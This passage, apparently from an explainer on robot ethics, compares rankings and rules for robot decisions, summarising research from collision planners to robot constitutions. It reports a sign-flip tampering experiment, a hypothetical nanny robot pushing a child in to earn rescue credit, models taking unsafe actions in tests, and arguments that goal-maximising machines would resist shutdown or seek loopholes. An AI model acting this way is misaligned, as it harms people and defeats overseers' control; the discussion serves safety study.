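In the example with the hole, the totals for the human are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so only going ahead right remains after the first step. The robot's own score of 4 for that action makes no difference. If the human were not nearby, every action would score 0 for her and all four would remain. The second step would then remove only going straight ahead, because it would take the robot into the hole.

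The engine treated the two humans in the test as one type and added up the harm to both. Designers could also give each individual a separate place in the order, but the result could depend heavily on who comes first. Suppose the lunch robot predicts that Cleo will fall if it squeezes past. If Cleo comes first, the robot waits, because her harm score is 30 if it waits, 60 if it sounds the horn and 100 if she falls. It never considers Ana's and Ben's cold food. If the order is Ana, Ben, Cleo, the robot first rules out waiting, because Ana's score is 30 if it waits and 5 otherwise. Ben's score is 5 for both remaining actions, so the robot compares Cleo's scores and sounds its horn.

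Dennis and colleagues point out that their filter can rule out an action that is bad for someone high in the order, however good it is for those lower down. They add that a sum with suitable weights can do the same, and that the 2014 robots worked this way. For example, suppose one action scores 4 for the human and 0 for the robot, and another scores 0 for the human and 10 for the robot. A plain sum favours the second action, by 10 to 4. Multiplying the human's score by three changes the totals to 12 for the first action and 10 for the second, so the first is favoured. With one human and scores of only 0, 4 and 10, a weight of three always puts the human first, because the smallest difference in the human's score then counts for 12 and the largest difference in the robot's is 10.

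This is consistent with the earlier result that no penalty weight can express strict priority, because that result concerns harms whose probabilities can be as small as we like. The engine compares definite predicted outcomes with a few possible scores, so there is a smallest difference between scores, and a large enough weight can make even that difference outweigh lower priorities.

For the model checking, the team replaced the arena with a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could move to any square in one step. At each step, each of the two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

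The team proved that the robot always reached its goal. They couldn't prove that the humans never fell, because sometimes one did. In some positions, the hole lay between the robot and the second human, so the robot couldn't reach her in a straight line without falling in itself. They did prove that a human never fell if the robot believed that she was in danger and that it had a safe path to her.

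They proved this for each human separately, which is surprising, since a robot that can reach either of two people may still be unable to save both. The team explain that this dilemma never arose in their set-up, because the robot's first move always took it to the far corner, and whenever both humans were in danger the hole blocked its way to the second. A further calculation showed that the first human never fell and the second fell with a probability of about 72%. These figures can't be compared with the 2014 results, because the grid was far cruder than the arena and the humans moved differently.

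The team also checked the engine without any environment. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. In every case, the engine selected an action that put the human in the hole only when all four actions did.

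So the engine applies its priorities correctly, but the proof doesn't cover whether the priorities or the predictions are right. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a person is safe, the engine will follow its priorities and still choose the wrong action. Dennis and colleagues list other limits. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it can lead the robot into a position where every next action is bad. It ranks an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances. It also can't let the robot come slightly too close to a human, even to save the robot from destruction, because it ranks any harm to a human as worse than any harm to the robot.

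### A hospital robot with a morality level

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice much like the lunch robot's. A robot delivering blood in a hospital finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move and wait, which delays the delivery, or sound a loud air-horn, which annoys people and is also dangerous near the operating theatre.

This robot ranks whole plans rather than single actions. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, its second is never to annoy anyone, and its goal is to deliver the blood without delay. A number called the morality level sets where the goal stands among the values. The goal comes after both values at level 3 and between them at level 2. The robot treats the ordered values and goal as priority levels when it compares two plans.

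| Morality level | Away from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (ordinary delivery) | Ask | Ask |
| 2 (urgent delivery) | Sound the horn | Ask |

At level 1, the goal would rank above safety, and the robot would sound its horn right outside the theatre. Grandi and colleagues therefore say designers should allow this robot only levels 2 and 3.

The method makes choices easy to explain, because each preference for one plan over another can be traced to a particular value or set of values. Comparing two given plans is quick, but establishing that no better plan exists can take far too long, and the team suggest that practical systems may have to settle for an approximation.

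The values in this framework are either satisfied or not, which would be a serious limitation for the lunch robot. It would violate "Never annoy anyone" equally whether it made a resident frown or left one as frightened as Cleo. The framework also assumes that the robot knows its environment and that each action has one certain result. Grandi and colleagues worked through the example on paper and left tests in simple robotics scenarios for future work.

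### A car that ranks its possible paths

A car can't be certain what its actions will lead to, because it doesn't know what other road users will do. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) describes a planner that accounts for this uncertainty. At each time step, the planner generates many trajectories and estimates the risk of each one to each road user. It then chooses the trajectory with the lowest cost-function value among those that meet its requirements.

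Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm that it would do. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, which gives the probability. Harm runs from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, for the greatest possible harm. The planner estimates it from the change in a person's speed on impact:

Δv for A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

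Here m and v are the masses and speeds of road users A and B, and α is the angle of the collision. The square root is the speed at which the two approach each other. If a 1,500-kilogram car and a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with her bicycle collide with an approach speed of 10 metres per second, her speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. A curve fitted to American crash records then gives the probability of serious injury, based on that change and the point of impact. One version of the curve is for people inside vehicles and another is for pedestrians and cyclists.

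The team excluded age, gender and other personal characteristics. They also declined to decide whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life. The planner works without an answer because it estimates only the probability of an injury of at least a certain severity.

A maximum acceptable risk then works as a cut-off. The planner takes a trajectory above the limit only if it has no acceptable alternative, so it might stay behind a group of cyclists rather than overtake them. When no trajectory is acceptable, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and compares only the risks. The limit applies to risk, whereas the lunch robot's cut-off applies to harm, so a trajectory that could lead to a severe collision can still be acceptable if the collision is unlikely enough.

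Among acceptable trajectories, the planner adds costs for risk, comfort and travel time. The risk cost combines four considerations:

- the average risk to all road users
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users
- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, whatever its probability
- a reduction for road users who are responsible for the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules

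The reduction is never total, so the planner always gives some weight to the safety of a careless pedestrian.

The first three considerations can conflict, as the lunch robot's figures show. The average and the difference in the table come from each resident's expected displeasure, and the worst harm is the highest possible score.

| Action | Average | Average difference | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|
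| Wait | 30.0 | 0.0 | 30 |
| Sound the horn | 23.3 | 36.7 | 60 |
| Squeeze past | 5.6 | 1.3 | 100 |

Squeezing past has the lowest average, while waiting does best in the other two columns. If the designers give the three equal weight and simply add them up, waiting scores 60.0, squeezing past 106.9 and the horn 120.0, so the robot waits. If they reduce the weight on the worst harm to below 0.33 and leave the others at 1, the robot squeezes past. (The planner also has an exponent that reduces the influence of the worst harm, because such harms are usually unlikely.)

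Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The main result was that cyclists and other vulnerable road users faced higher risks from a selfish algorithm than from the ethical one, according to *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly* by the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) in Munich, to which Poszler belonged. The Technical University of Munich (TUM 2023) announced plans to try the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

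### Whose estimate of risk?

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that Geisslinger's planner calculates everyone's risk from the car's own information. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in front may correctly calculate that it has left enough room, but the other driver didn't see it coming, so the risk is higher from her position. Tolksdorf and colleagues also mention a published criticism that some of the planner's principles can directly conflict, as they do for the lunch robot.

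Their own planner can minimise the risk from the car's perspective, the risk from other road users' perspectives, or the average of the two. They ran it in 683 simulated scenarios with junctions, merging lanes and a motorway, seven times each to cover the three options and different levels of uncertainty about what the car would do.

When the car used the average, it accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than when it considered only itself, and the risk to each of the others fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. These are percentages of different amounts of risk, so we can't subtract one from the other, but the combined risk was never higher with the average and was sometimes lower. The car that ignored its own risk did worst overall because it took on so much risk itself. An ordering that leaves out the robot's own passengers can therefore increase the total risk.

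Taking other drivers into account didn't always make the car drive more cautiously. It accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when their drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a larger gap when they couldn't. The simulated drivers never reacted to the car, and the team set the drivers' uncertainty by hand because good models of it don't yet exist. The results could differ on a real road because of either simplification.

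### A service robot that ranks its users' needs

The planners for cars use the same fixed weights for everyone. Reichert, Memon and colleagues instead let the people a robot serves set its priorities, in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (June 2026). Their work follows RobEthiChor, a 2025 system in which two robots negotiate for their users over something both need, such as a lift. In the new framework, one robot negotiates for both users.

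In the example, the robot is taking Alice and her small child to a bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, asks the way to a pharmacy. Each user's profile ranks reasons for giving someone priority, from 1 to 5.

| Reason for precedence | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Has a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Is in urgent need | 3 | 3 |
| Is elderly | 2 | 4 |

Alice has a child with her and is in a hurry, so her request scores 4 + 3 = 7 by her own ranks and 5 + 3 = 8 by Bob's. Bob's request scores 2 by Alice's ranks and 4 by his own. Alice's request scores higher under both profiles, so the robot continues to the bathroom.

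The robot reaches this answer in steps so that it uses no more personal information than it needs. It first presents Bob's age to Alice's profile, which rejects his request by 2 to 7. It then presents one of Alice's reasons to Bob's profile. If the reason is her child, his profile accepts by 5 to 4. If it is her urgent need, the score is 3 to 4 and his profile doesn't accept. If the negotiation ends without agreement, the robot uses a default such as first come, first served. Legal requirements and certain emergencies override the whole procedure.

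This method makes every comparison within a single profile, so the robot avoids having to decide whether Alice's 5 means the same as Bob's 5. But the method can produce agreement only when one user's profile favours the other user's request, so it gives no ethical answer when each profile favours its owner's request.

Reichert and colleagues invented 10 users and tested every pair twice, with each user interrupting the other once, which made 90 cases. They worked out the expected answer for each by hand, and the framework matched all 90. In separate speed tests, decisions took roughly 1 to 1.6 seconds, of which about one second was start-up time.

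The perfect score confirms that the software applies the profiles correctly, but not that real people would accept its decisions, because the team derived the expected answers from the same invented profiles. They tested the framework with a simulated TIAGo service robot and suggest user studies and trials in public places next. They also assume that users are mostly honest. A real user could falsely claim an urgent need to go first, and the robot can verify only some kinds of emergency, for example by scanning a boarding pass.

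### Reversing the ranking

A designer who changes the ranking can do more damage than a user who lies about an emergency, because the lie can mislead the robot for only one trip. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how much they would have to change to make a helpful robot harmful.

The experiment used two real Nao robots, one as the assistant and the other as the "human". The human had to choose between two places on the floor, which served as response buttons. One earned a reward and the other a penalty, and only the assistant knew which was which. The assistant could go to either button, point to either one, or do nothing.

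About once a second, the assistant worked out which button the human was walking towards and predicted where both of them would end up under each of its five actions. It assumed that the human would go wherever it pointed. It then scored the result for each of them by the distance *d*, in metres, from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

Someone standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and someone a metre away scores almost 1. The assistant had one score for the human and one for itself, and a single line of code determined how it used them:

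| Version | Value of an action | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Pointed to the right button when the human was going wrong |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the right button itself, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Pointed to the wrong button when the human was going right |

When the human was already heading for the wrong button, the aggressive version did nothing, because she would lose anyway. It never went to the right button itself. Its own score had no effect on its choice, so it gained nothing from her loss.

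All three versions made the same predictions. The assistant needed the same knowledge to harm the human as to help her, including what she wanted and how she would respond to advice. Checking the form of the ranking would not have revealed the change either, because reversing a complete and transitive ordering produces another complete and transitive ordering.

The harm a reversed ranking can do depends on the robot's options. If someone put a minus sign in front of the lunch robot's total, it would choose the option with the most displeasure. That option is waiting, which scores 90, while squeezing past scores only 16.9 on average. The robot would therefore serve everyone cold food but not knock Cleo over. It would be much more dangerous if it could also lock doors or hand out medicine.

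The experiment was small, and its human was programmed to trust the assistant. A real player might stop taking advice after losing a few times. Robots that follow rules share the weakness, because someone who can edit a robot's code can delete a rule as easily as change a sign. But the experiment does show that a very small change can turn a working ethical robot into a harmful one.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered requiring robots to verify their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineering can't prevent misuse of such robots and that governments need to regulate it by law. They warned that without such laws, developing ethical robots would increase the risk of misuse.

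## How does a ranking compare with a set of rules?

Designers who distrust rankings could instead give the lunch robot a rule such as "never push past a resident". The robot would then never squeeze past Cleo, however small the chance of a fall, and it would need some other way to choose between waiting and sounding the horn.

### Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov set out three laws of robotics in *Runaround*, a short story of 1942. In brief:

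1. A robot must not injure people, or let them come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey people, unless that would break the first law.
3. It must protect itself, unless that would break either of the other two.

The exceptions put the laws in order, like the priority levels described earlier. This order settles conflicts between laws, but not conflicts within a single law. If fright and hunger both count as harm, the lunch robot breaks the first law whether it sounds its horn or waits, and the laws don't rank the two harms.

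In *Runaround*, the second law (obedience) conflicts with the third (self-protection). A robot called Speedy has orders to fetch selenium on Mercury, but a gas near the selenium could destroy it. Speedy approaches to obey, retreats to protect itself, and ends up circling. Under strict priorities it would have gone into the gas, because the second law ranks above the third. But the order was casual, and the manufacturer had strengthened the third law because Speedy was expensive, so the two laws balance at a certain distance from the danger. Asimov's laws therefore work more like weights here than like strict priorities. The humans break the loop by putting themselves in danger, which triggers the first law.

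The philosopher Tom Sorell argues in Robohub's *Asimov’s laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* (2017) that Asimov's laws suit care robots badly. Falls are an everyday hazard after 65, and an elderly person can reasonably prefer the risk of a fall to constant monitoring. A robot that let her take a steep walk would break the first law because it would allow harm through inaction. Sorell thinks robots should respect a competent adult's decision as long as only minor injury results. This exception is sensible, but the robot has to predict how bad the injury would be to apply it.

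### A planner that checks for side effects

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to turn part of the first law into something a computer could check. They describe two machines that do damage while carrying out orders: a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a software agent frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files.

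Their planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, uses two kinds of condition. The machine must never make a "dont-disturb" condition false, even if a person orders it to. It may disturb a "restore" condition while it works but should put it right afterwards, for example by closing the drawers it has opened. Orders override restore conditions, so the priorities, from highest to lowest, are dont-disturb, the goal, and restore.

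Before the planner adds an action, it compares the action's effects with every dont-disturb condition. If it finds a possible violation, it has four responses:

- **Disavow:** the effect is already true, so the action would change nothing.
- **Confront:** the effect happens only in certain circumstances, and the planner makes sure that they don't arise.
- **Evade:** the condition allows an exception, and the planner arranges for the exception to apply.
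- **Refuse:** the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose the software agent must not delete any file that has no backup on tape. If asked to delete one, it must either copy the file to tape first or refuse.

The lunch robot could have a dont-disturb condition that Cleo stays on her feet. Suppose its software predicts that she will fall if it squeezes past while she isn't holding the handrail. The planner could confront this effect by having the robot ask her to hold the rail first. The ranking in the earlier sections would also have favoured this plan, but only if somebody had listed it as an option.

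The machine must avoid creating new violations, but it doesn't have to correct existing ones. This makes any set of dont-disturb conditions consistent, because a machine that does nothing violates none of them. It also means the lunch robot could roll past a resident who was already on the floor. Weld and Etzioni considered extending their conditions so that the machine would stop people from harming themselves. They expected users to find this extremely annoying and warned that the machine might spend all its time looking for dangers instead of working.

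They also considered a ranking but decided against it because a planner that must find the best plan may have to examine every plan, whereas one that follows constraints can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal without breaking a constraint. They admit that their constraints can express less than a ranking. Their planner also assumes that it has complete information, that nothing else changes the world, and that the effects of every action are certain, so it cannot represent a 2% chance that Cleo will fall.

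### Robot constitutions

In 2009 roboticists explained that they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws are in English. Language models have removed that obstacle. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) studies "constitutions", lists of rules in ordinary language that designers put in the prompt of the model controlling a robot.

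The team at Google DeepMind used software to write the rules from examples. They started with images of everyday tasks in homes and offices. A model that handles both images and text generated a change that would make a scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator drew the new scene. The first model then wrote instructions that would have good, neutral or bad results in that scene, along with rules to prevent the bad ones. The team also used hospital injury reports to produce more questions.

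The ASIMOV Benchmark tests whether a model can recognise undesirable instructions. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen while the stove is on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classed this as a violation, cited the relevant rule and suggested turning off the stove first. The benchmark contains about 2.9 million instructions, most of them for training. The test set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels.

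With the best generated constitution, the model's answers agreed with human judgement 84.3% of the time, more often than with constitutions written by people or with none. The team also developed an automatic process that amends rules to make them more nuanced, which raised agreement for one constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%. Even with the best constitution, the model disagreed with human judgement about one time in six. Some of those disagreements may not be errors, since people also differ about what is desirable.

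Sermanet and colleagues found that long, detailed constitutions worked better than short ones when the model was adversarial or compromised. A short constitution such as "do what's best for humanity" relies more on the model being well-intentioned. Detailed rules may therefore give some protection against the kind of tampering that turned the helpful Nao robot into a harmful one, as long as nobody tampers with the rules too.

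*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a successor, ASIMOV-2.0. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), it covers rare real-world injuries better and adds videos and questions about physical constraints. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, reports that every major model in the ASIMOV-2.0 tests violated constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. Those models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced.

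Google DeepMind (2026) introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. The benchmark tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, and whether it reports that a task is impossible or asks a person for help, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that the benchmark doesn't yet cover surroundings that change during a task or faults that occur at a particular moment.

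In tests, current models have refused some harmful instructions but taken other unsafe actions. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave four unsafe instructions to six models controlling robot arms. Four of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. But *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows Astra carrying a cup of milk over a power strip and Opus 5.5 dropping a phone into water. A rule against spilling liquid on electrical equipment might not have stopped Astra, because nothing had spilled yet. To apply the rule in time, the model has to predict that the milk might spill.

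### Where rules and rankings go wrong

Rules often fail in cases that their authors didn't foresee. "Never push past a resident" is wrong if the robot has to push past Cleo to reach someone who is choking, and it doesn't apply if a resident asks the robot to stay and talk. A ranking covers any action whose outcome the robot can predict and score. However, it can favor the wrong action if the designers have left out something important. If their scores ignore privacy, the robot might bring lunch to a resident who is in the bathroom to keep the food from getting cold.

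Adding more rules helps only up to a point, because the right action depends heavily on the setting. Sermanet and colleagues point out that picking up a chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing a table. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) cites an estimate that adapting a self-driving car's rule book to one locality would take nearly 200 rules, ordered in several different ways.

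More rules also mean more conflicts. Designers can put the rules in order, as Asimov did, or limit them to new violations, as Weld and Etzioni did. A complete and transitive ranking of a few options always puts at least one option first, but designers still have to resolve the conflict when they decide how much displeasure a fright is worth.

A rule is usually easier for the people around the robot to rely on. Cleo could learn that the robot never pushes past anyone, without knowing its estimate of her chance of falling. If the robot used a penalty weight of 2,700, it would not squeeze past her until the care home laid a non-slip floor, and then it would start doing so without warning.

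Rules can also produce results that surprise even the people who wrote them. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that wouldn't evacuate its occupants during a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and covers actions with both good and bad effects. The principle requires, among other things, that the overall result be good and that no bad effect be the means to a good one.

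The developers assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because lights use electricity, and a value of 10 to people's safety. Turning on the lights and evacuating would score 9, so a ranking by total would put this plan first. But the software ruled out the evacuation because people needed the lights to find their way out, which made a slightly bad effect the means to a good one.

The developers of that system couldn't agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards counting electricity use as a separate effect of the lights being on, which would take it out of the chain that leads to safety. They also argue that approval from the people affected isn't enough, because many people would have missed the problem when reading these rules. Designers also need to test scenarios, for example by checking whether the house evacuates in every fire, day or night. Rankings need the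 same kind of testing, and the model checking of the consequence engine shows that this is possible for simple ones.

A rule requires less prediction than a ranking only if it concerns the action itself. To follow "never push past a resident", the robot has to recognise pushing past, which may be hard if Cleo leaves it a 60-centimetre gap. To follow "never injure a resident", it has to predict injuries, just as it would with a ranking. Asimov's first law and the dont-disturb conditions also require it to predict outcomes.

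### The child in the water

A ranking can also go wrong when every prediction is correct. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) describes an imaginary robot nanny that gets credit for rescuing children. A rescued child is worth 0.5 and a child in the water is worth −0.2. If the robot adds up the values of the situations it brings about, pushing a child into a lake and then rescuing her scores 0.3. Leaving her on the shore scores 0, so the robot pushes her in if it is confident that it can save her.

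The reward for rescuing is part of the problem. The designers could give a rescued child the same value as one who was never in danger. But a robot that ranked only end results would then have no reason to prefer leaving her alone to pushing her in and rescuing her, because she is safe at the end either way. That ranking leaves out how the child came to be in danger and who put her there.

Yun and colleagues therefore tried scoring whole sequences of events. In the cases below, the child is already in the water at the start.

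| Scoring method | Rescue her | Rescue her, push her back in, rescue her again |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of all the situations | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Blame for bad situations after the start | 0 | −0.1 |
| Blame, with less for repeated situations | 0 | −0.05 |

The average doesn't distinguish the two sequences. Both blame scores favour rescuing her once, but they give the robot no credit for it, since the starting situation also scores 0. (They do penalise going home and leaving her in the water, which scores −0.15.)

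The team listed nine properties that a good scoring method might have, and none of their three methods has all of them. No method could, because one property sets the score of a single situation at zero and another sets it at the situation's own value. So the list doesn't rule out a satisfactory score, but the example does show that the designers have to account for the robot's responsibility somehow.

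### Can any set of rules become a ranking?

The obvious way to do that is to count the robot's push as part of the outcome. The designers could then rank every outcome in which the robot pushes a child below every outcome in which it doesn't.

If a ranking can capture one rule, it may be able to capture all of them. The philosopher James Dreier argued in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993) that we can turn any plausible moral theory into a ranking of outcomes by counting whatever matters in the theory as part of the outcomes. Philosophers call this "consequentialising" a theory. Hibbard similarly argues that if a set of rules gives a complete and transitive ordering of outcomes, designers can build a machine that follows the rules by maximising a number.

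Programmers have already turned Asimov's laws into something like a ranking. Dennis and Fisher describe a robot that compares possible tasks in pairs. A task is better under the first law if it keeps the human further from danger, and the second and third laws count only when they don't conflict with the laws above them. The team used the laws as a test case and didn't endorse them.

A rule is harder to rewrite as a ranking when breaking it once would prevent several other violations. Suppose five other robots are about to push past five residents, and the lunch robot can stop them only by pushing past Cleo. The rule "never push past a resident" forbids this, but a ranking that counts every push as equally bad ranks one push above five, so a robot following it would push past her.

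To match the rule, the lunch robot has to rank a single push of its own as worse than five pushes by others. Each of the other robots needs a different ranking, in which its own push is the worst. The rankings may also have to change over time. If the lunch robot could prevent five pushes of its own tomorrow by pushing past Cleo today, the rule would still forbid today's push, so today the robot must rank that push as worse than tomorrow's five.

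Dreier accepted rankings that differ from one agent to another. He thought moral theories differ most importantly in whether they give everyone the same aims, not in whether they rank outcomes. Campbell Brown replied in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that if a ranking can take any form, calling a theory consequentialist tells us nothing about it. He proposed a stricter definition with three conditions and showed that each one excludes some theories.

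The first condition requires every agent to have the same ranking, which excludes the special ranking that the lunch robot needs. The second requires some option to be permissible in every situation. A ranking of the three options meets this condition because it always puts at least one first, but a set of rules can forbid every option, as the cut-off of 80 did when Ana had missed breakfast. The third requires judgements about different situations to be consistent with each other.

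The lunch robot would have trouble meeting the third condition if it followed the rule "never take the most intrusive option available". When it can squeeze past, sound its horn or wait, the rule excludes squeezing past, and the robot sounds its horn because that causes less displeasure than waiting. If the corridor is too narrow to squeeze past, the horn is the most intrusive option, so the robot waits. No single ranking puts the horn above waiting in the first case and below it in the second. A consequentialiser could treat "sounding the horn when it could have squeezed past" as a separate outcome. But somebody would have to consult the rule to decide where that outcome belongs in the ranking, so the ranking would add nothing to the rule.

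The difference is even clearer under uncertainty. Barrington (2023) shows in *Absolutist AI* that a machine with absolute duties can't be described as maximising expected value. His machine puts duty above everything else, but it treats very small risks of breaking a duty as zero so that it can act at all.

In his example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If it isn't next, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and not pulling it will do no harm.

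Ronnie shouldn't pull the trigger if he knew that the chamber was loaded, because his duty would forbid him to shoot, or if he knew that it was empty, because he would have no reason to frighten her. But he doesn't know, and a 1% risk is small enough to round down to zero, so he should pull it if enough lives are at stake. Nobody who maximises expected value could reach both conclusions, because an option that is worse in every possible case also has a lower expected value.

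Barrington thinks this pattern makes sense for someone with absolute duties, since only the uncertain Ronnie has both permission and a reason to shoot. Critics could fairly reply that the pattern makes information harmful. If Ronnie could find out which chamber was loaded, he would know in advance that finding out would stop him from shooting, whatever the answer was.

### Ranked principles

Many practical designs combine the two approaches. Dennis and Fisher describe an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. The aircraft has four principles, from most to least serious: don't harm people, don't harm animals, don't damage the aircraft, and don't damage property. It favours the plan that violates the fewest and least serious principles.

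| Landing place | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Don't damage property |
| Field with power lines | Don't damage property |
| Field with people in it | Don't harm people |

The aircraft lands in the empty field if it can. If it can't, it lands on the road or in the field with power lines rather than in the field with people. The team checked this for every combination of these options. Each principle is a rule, but the ranking lets the aircraft choose a plan even when every available plan breaks a rule.

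As with the hospital robot's values, a principle is either violated or not, so the aircraft treats a field with one person in it the same as a field with fifty. The designers would have to add numbers to distinguish the two, which would bring back the problems of scoring.

### Robots that bend rules

Another approach keeps the rules but lets the robot break one when it has a good enough reason. Ramanayake and Nallur built a simulated robot that reminds a care-home resident to take her medicine. She puts off the first reminder and acknowledges the second, but the robot detects that she hasn't taken the medicine. It can report this to a care worker, record it, or remind her again.

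The robot has a rule for this situation, which is to report it. But reporting her may go against her wishes, so the robot also scores each option for her well-being and her autonomy. It accepts an option that breaks a rule only if two checks support it:

1. The scores and the risk must fit the robot's "character", a group of settings for how much it values well-being and autonomy and how much risk it will take.
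2. The most similar cases in a library of expert judgements must support the option.

A home that values independence more can raise the setting for autonomy. The robot will then consider breaking a rule for a smaller gain in autonomy.

Requiring both checks makes sense, because a mistake in the scores alone can't lead the robot to break a rule. However, all the judgements in the library came from one elder-care practitioner with more than ten years' experience, and another expert might have judged some cases differently.

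People make exceptions to rules too, as a study of jumping the queue found. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes the design. A group led by Edmond Awad asked 403 people about situations in a deli, an airport, a classroom and a queue for a bathroom. In one, a diabetic customer urgently needs sugar. In another, someone thinks they have left a jacket in the bathroom. The researchers varied three things:

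- how long the person would delay the queue
- how badly off the person would be if they had to wait
- whether jumping in would defeat the purpose of the queue

The third included whether the person wanted the main service and whether they had already waited their turn. For example, a customer who queued for an apple and found it rotten has already waited her turn.

People's acceptance of queue-jumping varied widely between situations. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* reports that a simple exception, such as letting anyone skip the line who doesn't want the main service, couldn't explain the variation. Some participants also accepted queue-jumping by a person they thought would gain little from it. This is hard to explain if people break rules only when the stakes are high.

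Knowing the purpose of a rule could also help the lunch robot. If its designers introduced "never push past a resident" to prevent falls, the rule has little point when the resident in the way is sitting in an armchair. But a list of rules usually doesn't include their purposes. The study also asked about people in queues, so it doesn't show that its participants would let a robot make exceptions.

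### Should some rules have no exceptions?

Barrington argues that a machine should have a few rules it never breaks, whatever the expected gain. His reason is safety, and he leaves open whether an ethical theory of absolute duties is true.

His first argument is that if a machine decides to do something terrible, its values are probably faulty. Suppose its designers think there is a one-in-a-million chance that they would ever want it to kill millions of people, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that faulty values would make it try. If it does decide to do so, faulty values are about 1,000 times more likely to be the reason. The designers can therefore forbid the action in advance and lose almost nothing.

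A duty not to kill people would also restrain a machine whose values were correct in some sense but unacceptable to us. A machine that maximised well-being might replace humans with beings that turned the same resources into far more happiness. Designers could try to prevent this by making the machine believe that humans are worth more, but an intelligent machine might discover that the belief was false, or draw other dangerous conclusions from it. The duty would restrain the machine without requiring it to believe anything false.

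Barrington thinks absolute rules could also make machines easier to switch off. A machine that maximises expected value has a reason to keep people from pressing its off switch if being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal. Researchers have tried to balance such a machine's values so that it has no preference about whether anyone presses the switch, but this has proved very difficult. A machine with a duty not to interfere with the switch could leave it alone even if it preferred to stay on. The same kind of rule could stop a learning machine from trying a disastrous action even once.

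He suggests two ways to train such a machine. One is to penalise it for taking an unacceptable risk, even if all goes well. For example, if a drug cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient, the machine would lose points for prescribing it even if the patient survived. The other is to train one part to suggest actions and another to veto those that are too risky. In both cases the designers have to word the rule carefully, because the machine will have a reason to look for loopholes. If the lunch robot may not push past Cleo, it might find that repeatedly sounding its horn at her works nearly as well.

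D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that advanced machines following standard versions of duty-based ethics need not be especially safe, although many people expect them to be because these theories usually include strong duties not to harm. He argues that a machine can be moral or safe without being both. A rude, dishonest chatbot that can talk only to a few researchers is safe, while a machine that follows a respectable moral theory could conclude that it should do something catastrophic.

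Part of D'Alessandro's argument is that we could never be sure a machine was following the right morality. We would have to choose the correct principles, train the machine to adopt them, and trust it to apply them properly and to approximate them well when it couldn't apply them directly. If we were 90% confident of each of these four, and they were independent, we would be only about 66% confident of them all. A mistake might also be irreversible, for example if it caused human extinction. He therefore puts safety before morality, but only when the risk of catastrophe is large enough.

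D'Alessandro and Barrington disagree less than it may seem. D'Alessandro argues against the hope that a whole moral theory will keep a machine safe, whereas Barrington proposes a few prohibitions that designers choose because they are safe. A designer could accept both arguments, and would not need to decide which moral theory is true before forbidding the lunch robot to push past anyone.

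## What should the robot do about a small chance of serious harm?

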